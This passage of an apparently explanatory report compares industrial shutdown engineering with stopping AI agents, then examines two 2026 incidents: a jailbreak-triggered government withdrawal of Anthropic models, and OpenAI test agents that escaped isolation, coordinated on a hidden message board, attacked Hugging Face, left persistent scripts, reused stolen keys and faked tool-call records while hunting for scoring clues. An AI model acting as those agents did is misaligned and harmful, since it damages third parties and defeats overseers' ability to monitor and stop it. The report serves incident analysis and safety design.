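The last row shows the effect of an incomplete test. Closing a shutdown valve completely would halt production, so staff often test it by moving it only part of the way. This shows that the valve isn't stuck but not that it seals. If a tenth of the faults escape every yearly test for twenty years, T for those faults is twenty years. They contribute 0.0175 to the total, while the nine-tenths that the tests do find contribute 0.008. A plant could pass every yearly test and still have a stop nearly three times as likely to fail as it would calculate by assuming that the tests find every fault.

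To qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL), a system must have a probability of failure in the right range and also meet the standards' requirements for its design, for backup channels at the higher levels, and for how people wrote and checked the software.

The lesson about testing applies to AI agents better than the number does. Engineers can estimate λ for a valve because many similar valves wear out at a fairly steady rate. A script that cancels an agent's credentials doesn't wear out, but it stops working when the bank changes its interface or somebody gives the agent a second account. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes in design or changes to it, and doesn't assign them a random failure rate. A company that claimed a failure probability of 0.009 for its kill switch would need to explain how it got λ, and I don't yet see a respectable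 source for it.

It makes more sense to test an agent's stop after every change than once a year, and to include the bank in the test. Checking only that the harness exits and the dashboard turns grey is a partial test, like moving a valve part of the way. For a full test, somebody also has to attempt a one-cent payment with the old credential and see the bank refuse it. The shutdown channel also includes the people who have to use it. After the death at Davis station, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes.

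### When a machine loses contact

A crane driver who works by radio has a stop button on a handheld unit, but the button does nothing if the radio link fails. IEC 60204-1, the source of the stop categories, therefore requires the receiver on the machine to check continually for a valid signal and the machine to stop automatically if none arrives within a set time. As with an emergency stop, the machine must not restart by itself when the signal returns. The 2005 edition allows a machine to keep running without a signal if it is carrying out a pre-programmed task beyond the range of its controls and no hazardous situation can arise there.

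A separate standard, IEC 62745 (IEC, 2017), adds more detailed requirements for radio and infrared controls. It distinguishes an active stop, which the control unit sends, from a passive stop, which follows when valid signals cease. It doesn't prescribe a communication protocol, so manufacturers can choose any radio technology that meets the safety requirements. A draft revision (IEC, 2025) adds cybersecurity provisions and calls for verification that commands affect only the intended machine.

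Railways adopted the same principle long before radio. Guards on a stalled train placed small explosive charges on the rails behind it to warn the next driver. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, which Perez consulted, a driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. He had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal.

### What silence would mean for an agent

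The purchasing agent doesn't depend on one particular radio link, so its operator would have to choose which lost connection should stop it. In the simplest version, the harness requests permission to continue from a control server every minute and stops if it gets no reply. This relies on the harness, which may be the part that has failed.

A better version puts the check at the bank. The bank issues an access token that lasts ten minutes, and only the control server can renew it. If the server fails or somebody switches it off, the token expires and the bank refuses the next payment, without anyone having to receive a stop message. The agent must not be able to renew the token itself, because it could then keep making payments after the server had stopped. Some proposals apply the same idea to chips, which would need a renewed licence to keep running.

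An agent can still do some damage in ten minutes. If it places an order every thirty seconds, it could place twenty more before the token lapses. Letting a token lapse, like cancelling it, doesn't clear the freight site's queue or stop a script that has its own credential. The operator must also make sure that silence doesn't trigger any action, as happened with the script in Lu's example.

This design causes false stops. Suppose the link fails twelve times a year for half an hour each time, leaving the agent out of contact for six hours, or 0.07% of the year. An ordinary purchasing mistake is unlikely to fall within those hours, so nearly all of these stops would interrupt an agent that was working properly. A crane depends on its driver from one second to the next, whereas the agent was already working without anyone watching. For an agent, the main benefit is that blocking the stop message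 no longer prevents the stop. This matters a great deal if an attacker or the agent itself might interfere with the link, but it matters little if the only concern is an ordinary mistake, such as ordering the wrong quantity of steel.

Railways give some idea of how much disruption false stops cause. Perez cites one British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. On current trains, an alarm that a passenger uses between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, as older alarms did. The driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

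This arrangement can leave people unsure whether their alarm has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage used the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told them. A person who triggers an agent's stop should get an immediate acknowledgement, even if the full shutdown takes longer.

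Plants reduce false stops by voting among three sensors and shutting down when two signal danger, so one broken sensor can neither stop the plant nor prevent a stop. If three complete channels each had the λ above and yearly tests, and their faults were independent, the chance that two had failed together would be about (λT)², or 0.0003. But if a tenth of the faults disabled all three at once, those shared faults would add about 0.0009. Three monitors that read the harness's log would share nearly all their faults, so voting among them would help very little.

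A short time limit on payments seems reasonable for the purchasing agent, because a false stop would delay only a few orders. The agent could keep comparing quotes while out of contact, like the machine that may finish a harmless task beyond radio range. If an agent manages cooling in a hospital or power for a water plant, halting it could be worse than leaving it running for ten minutes. Its operator could safely set it to stop on losing contact only if a simple backup controller were ready to take over.

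### How outsiders check these systems

Most of the evidence comes from the plant's owner. Under IEC 61511, the owner writes a specification that sets the limit, the required action, the response time and the safe state for each shutdown function. Before the plant starts up, staff test the installed system against that specification. Independent assessors then examine the design, the calculations and the test records and judge whether the system is good enough. IEC 61508 requires more independence when a failure could do more harm, ranging from a person outside the project to a separate organisation.

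As Perez describes it, the EU's Seveso Directive on major accidents requires plants to demonstrate their protective measures in a safety report. Member states must prohibit a plant from operating if those measures are seriously deficient.

The EU's new regulation on machines will require outside assessment of certain products. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories, most of them familiar hardware such as vehicle lifts. One category is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety component can consist entirely of software. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has officially put forward for the task.

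The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to the original text, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive until then. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, states that there is no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two.

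The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change this date, but it changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Most of the act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements, including one that reflects the "stop" button provision, to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

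It is less clear which components count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025) argues that a trained model qualifies even if it has stopped learning, because its behaviour emerged in training and can still be unpredictable. Intertek sells certification, so it benefits from a broad reading. A narrower reading would cover only components that keep changing in use, which would exclude most machine-learning products because they ship with fixed weights.

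None of these rules apply to the purchasing agent, because the European Union defines machinery, with few exceptions, as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part. The category of self-evolving components also covers the device that provides the protection, so a learned monitor that decides when to stop a press would fall under it, but a conventional stop button on a press controlled by a learned model would not.

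### Which checks need a fixed design

EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the regulation's assessment procedures, which differ in how well they suit products that change later. In a type-examination, a notified body examines a design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every product matches it. This procedure depends on a fixed design. Unit verification covers a single product as it is when examined. Full quality assurance suits changing products better because the notified body assesses the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products, including how it handles changes.

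Validation and proof tests also assume that the system stays the same after testing. They remain useful for an agent if the operator repeats them after each change, but someone has to know about the change. The formula λT/2 requires even more stability, because λ comes from the history of similar devices under similar conditions. By contrast, an inspector can test a stop on lost contact by disconnecting the control server and waiting. The inspector doesn't need to understand the agent, but the result covers only the accounts tested.

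EU machinery law counts a modification as substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. With an agent, the developer may update the model, the operator may add a tool, and the bank may change how quickly it stops accepting a cancelled token. Any of these changes could invalidate the last test of the stop, and the operator may hear about only one of them.

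An operator can avoid much of this by keeping the stop simpler than the agent. The program that counts orders and blocks payments can stay the same for years while the model changes every month. An assessor could examine that program almost as they would a plant's logic unit, and repeat the examination only when the program, its limits or its connections change. The connections would need the closest attention, because the stop would not cover a new account at a fifth service until somebody added it.

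## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to keep its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from foreign nationals. Nobody had planned for shutting the models off for only that group, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. It therefore cut off everyone, and the general public had no access for nearly three weeks.

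Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released both on Tuesday, 9 June.

### From the first call to the cut-off

On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called too. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the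 company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't describe. Fortune (2026) also reports the 90-minute deadline, but its source is also familiar with Anthropic, so the figure comes from one side of the dispute.

The deadline passed at 2:30. Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 8:50 the company posted a notice on its status page, preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

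The cut-off therefore took about nine hours from the 1 p.m. call and a little over four and a half from when Anthropic received the written order. Nobody had publicly agreed on a response time in advance, as the owner of a process plant must.

### Why an order about some users stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported. The order did not cover Americans using the models in the country, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

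A user's nationality is hard to determine remotely. An internet address gives a rough location, but it doesn't show that an engineer working in Chicago is French. A billing address identifies a company, whose staff may have many nationalities. If a customer has built Fable 5 into its own app, Anthropic may see the customer's account but nothing about the app's users. When an agent works overnight on its own, it is unclear whose nationality should count.

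A rough check would also have been risky, because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. If a model had four million foreign nationals among its users, a check that wrongly admitted 1% of them would let 40,000 people through without a licence. Switching the model off for everyone avoided that risk, and Anthropic could do it that evening.

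The nationality boundary was also a poor match for the hazard, since a jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one abroad. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the restriction covered foreign nationals most likely because Commerce used export control, the only legal tool immediately available.

Export control law lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes the Anthropic case as the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He argues that the law best fits model weights, which customers never receive. A control on weights alone would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some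 of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the related argument that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer hasn't received the model's technology. Commerce might reply that people can train a rival model on the answers, so access gives away much of what the weights contain. The company Legion Legaltech took the question to court on 23 June.

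On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of named organisations, explicitly including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could enforce this limit because it now had to know only which organisation an account belonged to. If the first order had used a similar list, some customers might never have lost access, but somebody would have had to compile the list before the emergency.

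The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies now consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a partial stop possible, but developers would have to collect identity documents from millions of people who use the models for ordinary work. Dividing customers by organisation, product or platform seems a better first step, because developers already hold most of that information.

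### What Anthropic switched off

Anthropic stopped answering customers' requests to the two models. Its other models kept running, and customers' harnesses, credentials and scheduled jobs, which Anthropic didn't control, kept working. Anthropic didn't delete the weights, since it put the same models back into service on 1 July.

| Meaning of "shut down" | Did the withdrawal meet it? | What an outsider could observe |
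|---|---|---|
| Users have no access | Yes, apparently, by about 10 p.m. on 12 June | Refused requests to Fable 5, and public notices |
| Inference has stopped | Almost certainly not | Nothing directly |
| No copy runs elsewhere | Anthropic made no such claim | Nothing |
| Effects already set in motion have ended | The order didn't require it | Each customer could check only its own agents |

The answer in the second row is inferred from what Anthropic did next. During the withdrawal, it trained a new filter for Fable 5 and measured how often the filter blocked Amazon's technique. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the old and new safeguards. All this work almost certainly required running the model. American staff could have done so without breaching the order, which didn't cover them. Ending all inference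 would have been a stricter stop, but it would also have delayed the repair that let the models return.

A customer's test would not have detected any of this internal use, because a refused request looks the same whether the servers are idle or busy with the company's own work. For Mythos 5, most outsiders couldn't check even the first row. They had never had access, so they could have learned nothing from a refusal and had to rely on Anthropic or one of its partners.

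Outsiders also couldn't compare Anthropic's actions with the government's order until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Before then, they knew the order mainly from Anthropic's description and officials' remarks to reporters. Someone who confirmed on 13 June that Fable 5 was unavailable probably wouldn't have known that the government had asked for a narrower stop.

### Cloud platforms and interrupted agents

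Many customers use Claude through other companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers it on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. Anthropic needed Amazon's help to cut off access there. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces an AWS notice in which Amazon explains that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The notice is timed at 9:26 p.m. Eastern, 36 minutes after Anthropic's own, but the announcement times don't show whether the models stayed available longer on Bedrock.

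GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day (GitHub, 2026). Other Claude models, including the older Opus 4.8, remained available on Copilot and Bedrock.

Much less information is available about agents that were in the middle of tasks. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), an article on a trade site, reports that running sessions began to fail and that new requests quietly went to Opus 4.8. It gives no source and no count of the agents affected. The behaviour may also have differed between products, since an automatic switch to another model depends on how the product or the customer's harness handles a refusal.

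If the purchasing agent's session had failed during a payment, the payment could still have gone through, as with any stop that only switches off inference. If its requests had gone to Opus 4.8 instead, the agent would have switched models partway through the job and kept buying steel.

A switch to Opus 4.8 was acceptable for the government's purpose, which was to remove one model's cybersecurity abilities. It would not have helped someone who wanted to stop a particular agent. Customers had no notice period to bring their agents to a safe state, and an order that takes effect immediately can't easily provide one. Operators can prepare by having the harness pause and alert a person when the model becomes unavailable.

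### The dispute over the evidence and the process

The government's reason was that Fable 5's safeguards could fail and expose dangerous abilities in cybersecurity. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein relays, a trusted partner showed officials a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly turned to export control when Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it.

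Anthropic complied but disputed nearly all of this. In a statement on 12 June, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a widely used model over such a finding, new releases would halt across the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, a power that proposed laws such as the AI Kill Switch Act would write into law, but it wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

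Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

Anthropic added on 30 June that, in one case, Fable 5 had gone beyond finding minor flaws and written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little. Anthropic has the most to gain from them, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could repeat the tests.

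Officials didn't have these results on 12 June. They had a demonstration and warnings from at least six companies, and the model had been public for three days. Stopping first and investigating afterwards can be reasonable in that position. ISO likewise doesn't want a worker to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop button. But the button stops one machine, and the factory can soon find out whether the alarm was justified, whereas this order had no end date and cut off a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

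Anthropic's objection to the process seems strong even if the danger was real. The company says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. An administration official told Axios that other models fell below the level Mythos had set, which would explain why the order covered only Anthropic's models, but the government had published no measure of that level. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was a security decision or a continuation of that dispute.

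### What had to happen before access returned

Bloomberg (2026) reported that the licence requirement was to last until further notice and that Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence. The government's conditions for lifting the restrictions were less clear. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to meet that condition. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that, in the later talks, officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic and the government had dealt with the security concerns.

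Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained barred. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but it was allowed back first because the government could name the organisations that would use it. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that suitable safeguards were now in place, but he reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

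For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But attackers can try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each were independent, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch repeated attempts. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

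For future models, Anthropic also promised to give the government more access before release, share information about significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for joint research. These commitments may well be useful, but they did not make Fable 5 safer on 1 July, so the restart seems to have depended on negotiation as well as a technical repair.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed its old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to tell what the new classifier had to achieve before Commerce would lift the order. When Mythos 5 returned, Axios noted that it was unclear how the original concerns had been resolved. Outsiders could see that access had returned, but the government had published no standard for judging whether it should have.

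Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Permission to restart and the restart itself were separate steps, as they are when a machine is reset. GitHub had Fable 5 back in Copilot on 1 July, according to its post as copied by TraeAI (2026), but Amazon was still working to return it to Bedrock that week, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

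## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents spent a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike the US government when it wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, Hugging Face did not know which model was involved or whom to call. It shut the agents out on Monday, 13 July, without finding out whose they were. A week later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, realised that they were probably its own.

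OpenAI was running the agents in ExploitGym, an internal test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. It meant them to work in isolation from the internet and from each other, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR with the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, although nobody had told them to. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

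### The order of events

The table combines OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* with METR's findings and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they decide it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server, rebuild it and resume the tests |
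| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on its servers at 16:07 | Nobody connects the tests with an attack |
| 12 July | The intrusion spreads to more systems | Many agents stop at about 01:30, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | The last recorded action comes at 14:14; Hugging Face locks the agents out | Other agents keep running and turn to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 July | It discloses the intrusion and says it doesn't know which model was responsible | |
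| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert arrives at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | It confirms details that match OpenAI's findings | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July.

OpenAI began stopping the tests just over six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. It was responding to a 19 July alert about unusual use of its internal accounts, which nobody had yet connected to Hugging Face.

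Hugging Face had ended the intrusion with its own controls. It closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working partly from a Modal customer's machine. These steps did not stop the agents, which were running at OpenAI. METR found that one agent interpreted an error message as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

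### Why OpenAI's controls were no use before 20 July

OpenAI was much better able to stop these agents than the developer in the purchasing example. It owned the models, ran the harness and could end the tests at any time. But it had no reason to use these controls until it knew that the agents were attacking another company.

Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker was using. It said in its 16 July disclosure that this might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No developer could have switched off an open-weight model, and to trace a commercial one, Hugging Face would have had to ask every large developer to search its records. Nobody would have known which company to send a shutdown order to, whether or not H.R. 9917, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would cover such an incident.

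The evidence was also hard to trace and analyse. The agents had gone through other companies' systems, so the traffic didn't lead directly back to OpenAI. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, and the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. Hugging Face first tried to examine the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead.

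On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account.

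An operator may trace suspicious activity to its source and still not stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the right evaluation but advised against stopping it. When the server failed in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests two days later.

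### What identifiers and shared logs would have changed

An agent identifier is a label, sent with each request, that names the company responsible for the agent. It would tell a steel marketplace whom to call about the purchasing agent, but it would probably have done little to help Hugging Face. These agents were using other people's credentials and other companies' machines, and they had no reason to pass a label along. OpenAI could have added one to all traffic leaving its network, but the agents got out by a route OpenAI didn't know was open. If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, a request without one might at least have looked suspicious.

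Sharing logs would have helped more. Hugging Face had a server name and an account name that OpenAI could have searched for in its own records. If they had done this on 17 July, when OpenAI got in touch about its data, they might have found the link three days earlier. They could have found it a week earlier by doing this on 13 July, assuming Hugging Face had already extracted the names from its logs.

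Neither comparison would have shortened the attack on Hugging Face, which was over by then. An earlier match would have helped OpenAI, whose agents had several more days to work their way into OpenAI's own network. Only a match during the weekend of 11 and 12 July could have shortened the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend detection had been too slow.

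Companies have good reasons not to exchange whole logs, which contain customers' data and working passwords. Hugging Face valued being able to do its analysis without any of that leaving its machines. But the companies would only have needed to exchange a few server names, account names and fingerprints of stolen credentials. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a credential, which two companies can compare to check whether they hold the same credential without revealing it. The technical part seems fairly easy, but it would be harder to get every developer to search its records promptly when a company it has no contract with reports an attack.

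### What stopped, and when

The largest stop during the attack has no known cause. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped together, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them, because they had not been discussing an approaching limit on their running time. OpenAI's list of key events does not include this stop.

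The attack slowed but continued. Agents that were still running copied Hugging Face's source code early the next morning. The intrusion ended only when the agents lost access on 13 July. Halting most of a group of agents, even the ones giving the orders, is therefore much less effective than halting all of them or cutting off their access.

The agents' work could also continue after they stopped running. METR describes one agent that passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger budget. Others set up programs that would send information to the group after the agents themselves had finished running, much like the script in Lu's example. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. An inspector who had confirmed that every agent from the first attack had stopped running would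 have missed this.

In the first hours of the cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI's staff ended six programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running.

Stopping the internal model took longer:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
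- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and to others derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

The report of 23 July would have misled any outsider who relied on it, although the staff who made it presumably believed it. OpenAI owned the weights, yet it took nine days after identifying its agents to find the last version it has reported. To claim that a whole family of models has been shut down, a company needs a complete list of saved versions, and an inspector should ask how the company knows the list is complete.

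OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol and says the incident did not affect the availability of its products. Withdrawing Sol from customers would have achieved little, because the attack came from test runs with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI could stop separately.

### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

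The first batch was much smaller, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first batch, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a good test of whether a company has handed over everything, because it compares two records instead of relying on the company's assurance.

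The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the internal model. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in. Since nobody could read so much material in six days, the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out.

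The period investigated ended before OpenAI stopped anything on 19 July. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' task also did not include assessing OpenAI's response or its planned fixes.

They could therefore support Hugging Face's account of stopping the agents, because the transcripts show agents losing access on 13 July. They had no means of checking OpenAI's statement to them that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. An independent check of the shutdown would have needed a list of the model's saved versions and the records of the servers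 that could run them, both from after 29 July.

METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would also examine how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. A reader commenting on a copy of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggests that the law should compel it after serious incidents. Compelled access seems right for checking whether a dangerous model is still running, because an invited investigator can learn a great deal about what agents did, but only for the days the company chooses to include.

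### The thirty-minute rule

Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause an agent's activity after a serious alert unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI describes a series of monitors, starting with simple detectors that track the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to slower, more capable systems. Those systems examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour, and they have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false.

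On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the first alert. If the rule had applied to that alert, they would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33. In the five hours after that, agents took full control of a server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

Responding within an hour can still be too slow. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers, so a response an hour after that extraction would have come too late to prevent the posting. But the agents had first reached the internet more than three days earlier, and an alert then would have left plenty of time. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging,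 but OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different one.

False alarms are the main drawback. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents a week and the monitors wrongly paged staff about one in a thousand of them, staff would get 20 false alarms a week, or about 1,000 a year. If they cleared nine in ten within the half hour, they would still pause two harmless tests a week. This seems acceptable for internal tests, because OpenAI would lose only time and computing power by running them again. It might not be acceptable for an agent managing a customer's payments.

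The 18 alarms that staff do clear each week may be the greater danger, because staff could start to explain away a real one, as happened at DuPont's La Porte plant. The risk is higher in cybersecurity tests, where agents are supposed to behave like attackers. The responders on 27 June had an explanation for what they saw, and a similar explanation could still persuade someone under the new rule that an alert was false.

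OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the meantime, it is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt every test of a given type at once. An automatic stop would avoid the half hour of discussion but also remove the person who might notice a mistake. It makes most sense for events that need little interpretation. If an agent connects to the internet without permission or creates an administrator account, the system could stop the run immediately. A suspicious sentence in an agent's reasoning is better left to a person to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research has found chain of thought to be an unreliable guide to a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce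 that risk.

The monitors also need records that agents can't alter. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither report establishes whether they do. An automatic shutdown would depend on the monitors having a record that agents can't fake.

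The published procedure starts with alerts from OpenAI's own monitors and staff. A company in Hugging Face's position would still have to work out whose agents it was dealing with before it could ask anyone to stop them.

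## Agents that hold accounts at other companies' services

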